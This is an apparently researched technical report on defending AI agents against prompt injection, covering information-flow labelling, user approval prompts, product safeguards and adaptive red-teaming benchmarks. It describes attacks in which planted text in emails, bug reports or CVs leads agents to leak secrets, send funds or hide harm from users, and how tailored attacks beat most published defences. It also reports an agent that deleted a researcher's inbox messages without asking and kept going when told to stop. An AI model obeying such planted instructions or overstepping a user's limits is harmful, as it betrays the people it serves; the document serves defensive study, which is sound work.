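Spotlighting, which only marks text, did almost perfectly on AgentDojo here, so a low attack success rate on that benchmark is no longer strong evidence for a defence. The ASB results are more informative, and CaMeL's 13.8% attack success rate there looks inconsistent with its reputation for guarantees. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. The ASB result may be partly because ASB places attack tools among the legitimate ones, while CaMeL assumes its tools are trustworthy. It also depends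 on the policies the researchers used for CaMeL. The guarantee may have held as stated but not covered the attacks that succeeded.

APEX's guarantee also has conditions. A model writes the contract, and a model chooses when several values fit a clause, so a misreading of the request could permit the wrong action. The two checks matter to different degrees. Without the backwards check, 57.6% of attacks on ASB succeeded, while removing the decoys made no difference there. On MCPTox, a test of poisoned tool descriptions, removing the decoys raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6.45%.

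### Labels for the invoice agent

Contoso's invoice agent is a good test of these ideas because it has to answer people outside the company. Contoso wants it to explain payment terms to a supplier without revealing internal policy, such as the largest late fee the company will pay without objecting.

Suppose Contoso splits the agent's finance policy file into supplier terms and internal policy. The labels could then be:

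| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Contoso's instructions to the agent | Trusted | Finance staff |
| The email, including the sender's address | Untrusted | The sender and finance staff |
| Supplier terms | Trusted | Everyone |
| Internal policy | Trusted | Finance staff |
| An answer based on the email and the supplier terms | Untrusted | The sender and finance staff |
| An answer based on the email and the internal policy | Untrusted | Finance staff |

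The reply address is untrusted because an outsider supplied it, but it is also correct. If Contoso applied the trusted-action rule to every input, the agent could never reply to anyone. Contoso has to allow the address and text of the reply to be untrusted, but still require that the decision to reply come from its own instructions. A CaMeL-style plan would meet that requirement because it would include the reply step before the agent opened the email.

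The permitted-flow rule then does the important work. Before the agent sends a reply, the check is

sender ∈ readers(reply).

The check allows an answer based on the supplier terms but blocks one that draws on internal policy, regardless of the email's wording or how the quarantined model rephrased the text. It also keeps one supplier's negotiated terms out of a reply to another.

Applying this check to every reply is important. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either rule, reasoning that a trusted decision to share something is deliberate. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works the same way. With the invoice agent, requiring only one rule would leak the internal policy. Contoso's instructions always call for a reply, so the decision to send one is always trusted, but the outsider's question determines which text goes into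 the reply.

The file also has to be split, because a single label for the whole file would have to be the stricter one, and the agent could not then answer any questions. The check fails if an employee puts a confidential paragraph in the supplier terms.

The customer record needs a similar exception because the payment details come from the email. Contoso could let the agent write untrusted details into a draft record and keep the untrusted label attached to them. Another agent that read the record later would treat those details as an outsider's words. If the database drops the labels, that protection ends as soon as the agent saves the record.

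### What the guarantees cover

Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking enforces explicit secrecy, which means that if two situations differ only in their secret data and the same sequence of tool calls runs in both, an outsider sees the same results. So secret data can't be copied, directly or through a chain of variables, to a place where an unauthorised person can read it. The trusted-action rule also prevents untrusted text from choosing a consequential action or supplying an input that the policy requires to be trusted.

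Both guarantees depend on correct labels and policies, trustworthy tools and an honest user request. If those conditions are met, the guarantees hold for any wording an attacker might try, but they leave out several things.

The definition compares runs with the same tool calls, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which calls the agent makes. If the invoice agent replied only when the internal policy permitted a late fee, a supplier could learn something about that policy from its silence. Timing can also leak information. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that covers such leaks, but it would stop the agent from doing almost anything visible after reading a secret.

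Text from an untrusted email may go into a permitted message without any check that it is true. An instruction in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, or a forged invoice could put a thief's bank details into a draft record. Requiring trusted inputs would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer summarise email or record invoices.

**Wrong labels and policies.** Narisetty and colleagues consider the initial labels a weak foundation for all these systems. Nearly all of the systems label everything the user enters as trusted, even text pasted from a web page. An attacker who takes over a supplier's email account gains access to everything the supplier is allowed to read.

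If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, the email has to influence the plan, which the rules exist to prevent. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as depending on data in this way, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. FIDES fails many of the banking tasks by design because they involve following instructions in a file. APEX's contract can't fully express such requests either. Prudentia lets the user declare an email trustworthy, so a list of ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten, but a hidden eleventh job would also be trusted.

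Labels only get stricter as data is combined. An assistant that has read emails from ten people in one session may end up with text that only its own user is allowed to read, so it can't reply to any of the ten. Starting a new session for each email, as the invoice agent already does, avoids this problem. That is less practical for a copilot whose user wants one answer drawn from the whole inbox.

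### Use in products in 2026

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, where one public report contains a hidden request to post a file of secrets in a comment. The model may be fooled, and the rules let it open the file. But the file's contents are private and the comment would be public, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

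If a developer forgets to label a tool, its data counts as trusted and public by default. This makes the feature easy to adopt, but a single omission can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse the default. Reversing it seems safer for any agent with access to private data.

GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for checking those labels. The labels are coarse, with everything from a public code repository marked untrusted and public, and everything from a private one marked trusted and private. This handles the attack in Microsoft's example but would miss hostile text from someone with access to the private repository. Copilot CLI's checks also cover only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers.

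GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on a project's code and discussions, use a simpler method based on the same theory. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the project sets a minimum level of trust for the content its agent may read. According to GitHub, a gateway removes anything below that level before it reaches the model, and logs what it removed. The system doesn't have to track labels through the model's reasoning, because the model never receives the untrusted text. The drawback is that the agent can't help with bug reports the gateway removes. GitHub therefore suggests a low threshold for agents that only sort reports and a high one for agents that change code. It also lets a project's maintainers admit a particular item by reacting to it with an emoji.

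Google's Chrome browser uses less of the design. Google says that the two-model idea and CaMeL partly inspired its User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks the browser agent's proposed actions. Google Cloud says the critic receives only a description of each action, which shields it from hostile web pages. But the critic is still a model making a judgement, so isolating it doesn't guarantee that it will judge correctly.

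## Asking the user to approve risky actions

Rules and automatic checks can't always decide whether to allow an action. For example, a payment to a new supplier may be what the user wants or the result of a planted instruction, and sometimes only the user can tell which. The orchestrator can then hold the tool call and ask the user whether to proceed.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules first block forbidden actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person then decides the rest. The framework sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. On that basis, an agent should normally ask before making a payment, messaging an outsider, permanently deleting something, or sending private information to a new destination.

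The software has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when told to. An orchestrator can instead hold each deletion until someone approves it.

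### What a useful request shows

An approval request should show the actual recipient, amount and data, taken directly from the tool call that is about to run. If the agent writes its own summary, a hijacked agent can describe an email to a stranger as a routine update. The software should ask again if the recipient, amount or data changes after approval.

Exact details in an approval request may still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an external auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads it to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that the user has forbidden sending it.

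The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
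| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version quotes the user's restriction, then states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts added a further gain, but it could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the harm depended on a chain of steps.

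Coding agents often ask users to approve a command without showing its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files. In 31 of them, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

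### How many requests a rule produces

Suppose a copilot makes 200 tool calls in a working day. It does 150 searches and reads, edits 30 drafts and calendar entries, and permanently deletes one file. It also sends 12 emails to colleagues, five to known customers and two to new outside addresses. For the table, suppose the user spends 33.2 seconds on each request, the median for the consequence version above.

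| The copilot asks before | Requests per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 200 | 111 minutes |
| Any edit, email or deletion | 50 | 28 minutes |
| Any email or deletion | 20 | 11 minutes |
| Any email to an outsider, or deletion | 8 | 4 minutes |
| Any email to a new outside address, or deletion | 3 | 2 minutes |

Few users would tolerate the first rule for long. The last rule is easy to tolerate, but it wouldn't trigger an approval request if a planted instruction made the copilot send one customer's records to another known customer. Information-flow labels could add a request only in that case.

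### Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url asks the user for approval only when a web address might carry information out. *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a Londoner who asks where to buy a car. ChatGPT may offer a link ending in "car_search/London", and opening it tells the car site where the user lives. This is useful, but a planted instruction could lead the agent to put private information in an address and load it in the background, perhaps as an image, without the user noticing.

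OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts scans the public web and records the addresses it finds.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets.
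4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

This method doesn't have to recognise private information, which an attacker could disguise. In OpenAI's description of Safe Url, the approval request also shows the user what information would be sent.

OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would cause so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them. Safe Url also causes false alarms, since a harmless page may be missing from the crawler's records. If a site's owner asks OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site.

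Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that, as its author understands it, ChatGPT also trusts any address the user has typed into the chat. The post calls the method a significant improvement but notes that small leaks are still possible. It also warns that OpenAI's developers may forget to apply the check, as happened with an earlier version that was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. The check covers only data leaked through the address itself, so a page that passes can still contain planted instructions.

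OpenAI uses Safe Url when its Atlas browser opens pages and when Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, searches or follows links. ChatGPT's apps and its Canvas workspace run code in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

### Confirmation steps in current products

Google's Chrome similarly accepts addresses written by its agent's model only if they are known public ones. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) also describes three kinds of confirmation. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the last step to the user. Ordinary software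 checks the site list, but a model may have to judge whether an action is consequential, so the agent may sometimes fail to ask.

OpenAI often designs its agents to ask the user before they send an email or complete a purchase. Its Atlas browser also has a logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts. Sometimes an agent asks because it has detected an attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes a test in which the user wanted an out-of-office message, but a planted email told the agent to send the user's CEO a resignation letter. After a security update in December 2025, the agent detected the attempt and asked the user what to do.

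Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five OpenAI and Anthropic agents in May and June. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT needed approval. Even if an agent asks the user before sending an email, the user may therefore not have approved what the agent reads.

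Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but Claude sometimes acted without asking, such as when it created an email draft. Users could prevent this only by revoking access to the tool. Anthropic has since reduced its reliance on approvals. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes some features instead of asking the user to approve their use. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) names executives and security teams as the mode's intended users. The mode became available on enterprise plans in February. It turns off agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads, and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. The user can't be talked into approving these actions because ChatGPT can't take them.

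OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists some gaps. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and company administrators decide which connected apps remain available. Users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat, so the protection again depends on their judgement.

### How carefully people read requests

Users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, though they may have disliked the proposed work rather than thought it unsafe.

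In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers didn't reject the command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default.

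In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, with no attacker involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

| Who decided when to ask | People | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% |
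| A model | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who set rules got fewer requests but didn't make more careful decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules had already blocked or allowed some actions, so the last row covers slightly different choices from the others. Counting every unrequested action, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when the assistant always asked. People in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

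Tired users turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission could therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved without paying attention.

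### When the agent misleads its user

A hijacked agent may also persuade its user that a harmful action is a good idea. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate from CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single warning at the start noticed a problem, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside each answer and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the benefit of the stronger warnings is uncertain.

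These people were judging an agent's work, not approving tool calls, but a precise approval request would not have solved their problem. If the agent has convinced a manager that the wrong candidate is the best one, a request to invite that candidate looks correct. The Decoder complains more broadly that comparing prompt injection to ordinary scams shifts responsibility for a flaw in the technology to users.

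A common argument is that people pay attention to approval requests that are rare and specific. The evidence is stronger for specificity than for rarity. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding facts to the requests and arranging them well cut harmful approvals by more than half. Yan's participants were no more careful with ten requests than with 18, though neither number is likely to tire anyone. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that the number of requests matters over a longer session.

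Real users may well miss a larger share of harmful requests than participants did in Hossain and colleagues' study, where 24.2% got through with the best design. Half of the requests in that study were harmful, whereas someone who gets three requests on each of 250 working days and faces one attack a year has to spot one harmful request among 750. Approval is most useful when the details of a request would reveal the mistake, as with a wrong recipient or amount, and is a poor safeguard when the user would need to investigate to find anything wrong.

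### Agents with nobody to ask

Contoso's invoice agent works with no employee present, so it has to send approval requests to someone in finance, who may not see them for hours. In the meantime, the agent can refuse the action or set it aside.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when a script starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or hook allows it. This default is safe, but the developer has to predict what the agent will need. A developer who gets tired of failed runs may write a rule so broad that it allows almost anything.

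The invoice agent could instead save each payment or unusual reply as a draft and move on to the next invoice. An employee would later approve the exact contents, and any change after that would cancel the approval. But the queue can get long. If 100 agents each produced three requests a day, one reviewer would spend about two and three-quarter hours a day on them at 33.2 seconds each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that one person can't judge requests for many agents, although its results on fatigue come from a simulation.

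Software can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues also ran the monitor behind their approval requests as an automatic gate, with no person involved. The monitor tracks what each file was made from and classifies each action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. They tested it with two small open models as agents, using 120 attack runs for each. The gate cut the number of runs in which harmful actions went ahead from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

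The gate blocked unknown actions as well as forbidden ones. When some of the records it relied on were missing, the share of harmless runs the agent completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown actions to a person, with a note of what is missing, so that the reviewer spends time only on actions the software can't settle.

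## Testing guardrails against attackers who adapt

Many published attack success rates come from tests that use attacks created before the guardrail. These tests measure how well a guardrail stops known attacks. Real attackers can study the guardrail and change their approach when an attempt fails, so it may do much worse in deployment.

### How a test works

A test needs legitimate tasks for the agent, planted instructions that it reads while doing them, and an exact definition of a successful attack. The tester runs the test with and without the guardrail. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that many later studies have used. It has four simulated environments and pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

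| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants money sent to the attacker's own account. The test runs like this:

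1. The software fills a simulated bank with harmless made-up data.
2. It inserts the planted instruction in text that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent has to read for this task.
3. The agent works until it finishes.
4. One short program checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly, and another checks whether money went to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs for step 4 because planted text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as the judge.

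The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. One attacker goal in the travel environment required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate was 0% despite behavior that few users would call safe.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent can't do the harmful task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails at the ordinary request, its failure to carry out the planted instruction isn't evidence of good security.

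In one of the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted content, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the pairings of a user task with an attack, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, so limiting the tools couldn't prevent it.

### What AgentDojo can still measure

In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks, even without attacks. The best current models complete more than 90% and resist nearly all of its standard attacks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 11 models that anyone can download. Reflection ran AgentDojo's tasks in its own agent software, with 949 attacks on each model. It then repeated the test with a short policy in the developer's prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results. The table shows seven of the models.

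| Model | Tasks completed, no attack or policy | Attack success rate, no policy | Attack success rate with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 92.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 87.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 43.4% | 1.1% |

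Five of the 11 models had attack success rates below 1% without the policy, which is too low for this test to show whether a guardrail helps them.

Reflection states that these results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Every attack used the same message template, and nobody adjusted it to get around the policy. Against that fixed template, a few sentences in a prompt seem to solve most of the problem for a vulnerable model (last row), and Inkling 1T completed as many tasks with the policy as without it.

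Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent attacker could still find a working attack in most scenarios. A customer who saw only Beam's AgentDojo figure would have far too much confidence in the model.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks is easy to prepare for, sometimes by accident, as when a classifier's training data resembles its test data. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this when they released AgentDojo, and they designed it so that other researchers could add attacks. In their tests, even choosing the best of four standard wordings for each pair of user task and injected task raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points.

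In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of fitted attacks |
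|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Classify text as malicious or acceptable | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as malicious or acceptable | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

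The first two defences had allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, and Meta SecAlign had allowed 2%. Attacks adapted to StruQ also succeeded in every case the researchers tried. Two more of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect mainly against jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. For Data Sentinel, the researchers instead measured how accurately the model did the attacker's task. Its accuracy was more than 80%, about the same as with no defence.

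The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. So a defence that survives an automated attacker may still fail against people.

These figures don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the attacks on classifiers could use the classifier's score as feedback. They wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. The defences also faced different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is better than the others. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and a current model behind the same classifier would probably resist more attacks on its own.

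The result is still a strong reason not to trust a score on fixed attacks, because defences of several different kinds failed in the same test. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence secure and can at best show that skilled people tried hard to break it and failed. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### A competition with hidden attacks

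Public competitions are one way to recruit many attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with support from several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

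In most scenarios, an attack had to cause harm and stay hidden from the user to succeed. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about an important contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives no sign that anything is wrong. In nearly every scenario, a program checked the agent's action. A language model usually scored the final answer too, and its criteria always included concealment. In seven scenarios, success depended only on the action.

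Gray Swan added this requirement because people often read an agent's final answer but not the long log of its tool calls. Dziemian's (2026) summary for the company, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes the central question as whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing. A user who doesn't notice has no reason to stop the agent, change a password or report the incident.

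Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because success also required concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the other criteria. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions did, which implies that it acted harmfully in roughly 2% of attempts. For a company worried about stolen data, the 2% matters more, because the data is gone whether or not the user notices.

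Attack success rates also varied by type of agent, from 4.8% on agents using ordinary tools to 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American institute CAISI, stresses that every model failed at least once, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

The conditions favored the attackers in three ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try an attack before submitting it for judging. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, so they couldn't follow up on its reply.

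The organisers also asked companies to turn off any filters and guardrails around their models. The results therefore show how many attacks a guardrail might have to catch, but not how many it would catch.

### Later rounds and the bounty

According to Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

A larger contest opened on 20 October. It offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Reflection describes the targets as production agents, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models on the public platform have their guardrails on. The contest should therefore provide evidence about whole products, which the March results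 could not. Gray Swan had posted no results by early November.

Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes much more technical knowledge than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. When results do appear, a falling success rate could therefore mean that agents have become safer, that fewer experts took part, or both.

### An adaptive test of Progent

All 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* relied on a model to recognise or resist attacks. Systems such as CaMeL and Progent instead use ordinary code to decide whether a tool call may run, and attackers can't persuade that code. Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that most of the evidence for these systems also came from fixed attacks. Progent's designers had tested it against some adaptive attacks, but the field had no standard independent test.

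Narisetty and colleagues then ran such a test on Progent. A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them after reading a tool result, so the researchers designed an attack to make that model permit the harmful call. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They paired the first eight user tasks from three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal, for 160 pairs, and ran the whole test three times.

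| | No Progent, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped about five in six of the standard attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard ones. Progent's designers had reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, so two teams using very different models got similar results.

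But the new attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that changing it to mislead the model writing the rules also made it less persuasive to the agent. The Slack test also has only 40 pairs, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to two or three attacks per run. Running the same pairs three times shows that the result is repeatable, but doesn't test Progent in new situations. The workspace results add no evidence about Progent, since the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without it.

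With Progent, the agent in this test also completed 40% fewer tasks under the standard attack and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A better model would probably write better rules, so the agent would fail fewer tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test a strong, automatically optimised attack or one that uses only permitted actions, the kind fixed rules are least likely to stop. Attackers can also adapt to defences outside the model. In the APEX study, CaMeL let more attacks through when they were adaptive, though still far fewer than most of the 12 defences did. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Checks outside the model seem harder to get past, but the evidence so far is thin.

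### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This calculation is a useful warning about small percentages, but it is a poor forecast because real attempts are not independent.

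One reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in 20 and never on the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only about a 5% chance of success, because repeated attempts will almost certainly succeed if the task is vulnerable but won't help otherwise.

The competition results partly fit this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. They beat the model in 13 scenarios, compared with about 30 expected if they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success.

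Results from an automated test of the same model in coding environments also differed from what the simple formula predicts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results, shown below next to the figures expected from the first attempt if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
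| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Because attempts resemble each other, a large number of them may test only a few ideas. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. In Gray Swan's three-week competition, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

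The effects described so far make the 63% look too high. It can also be far too low, because an attacker can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the more robust models, at least half worked a second time. An attack with a 50% success rate would hijack about 100 of 200 similar agents, whereas we would expect only one hijacking at the average rate of 0.5%.

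Attackers can also practise on one model before attacking another. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who learns to beat a strong model may therefore need very few attempts on a weaker one.

Finally, the defender may react. If repeated failures trigger an alert and someone blocks the attacker's account, the attacker may never reach a 200th attempt. To measure how often attackers succeed within 200 attempts, a developer needs to run 200 in each scenario with the monitoring on and count the scenarios where at least one succeeds.

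### A checklist for vendors' claims

Suppose a vendor claims that its guardrail blocks 99% of prompt injections. A buyer should ask:

- **What did the attacker know?** The most useful test uses attackers who know how the guardrail works and can see which attempts fail. If the vendor used a public set of attacks, the 99% applies only to those attacks. Knowledge of MELON's design raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.
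- **How many attempts did the attacker get?** If 1% of attempts get through, 200 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. The vendor should report the share of scenarios in which any attack worked, as well as the share of attempts. It should also give the results without the guardrail, since the agent's own model may have stopped most of the attacks.
- **How many harmless items did it block?** A guardrail that blocks everything stops every attack. The false positive rate should come from the same version and settings as the 99%, and from material like the buyer's own emails and documents.
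- **How many legitimate tasks did the agent complete?** The buyer needs this figure with the guardrail on and off, and both with and without attacks. An agent that does very little can have a low attack success rate. Reflection gives this as part of the explanation for Nemotron 3 Ultra's 1.2% on AgentDojo, because that model completed only 61% of the tasks even when nobody was attacking it.
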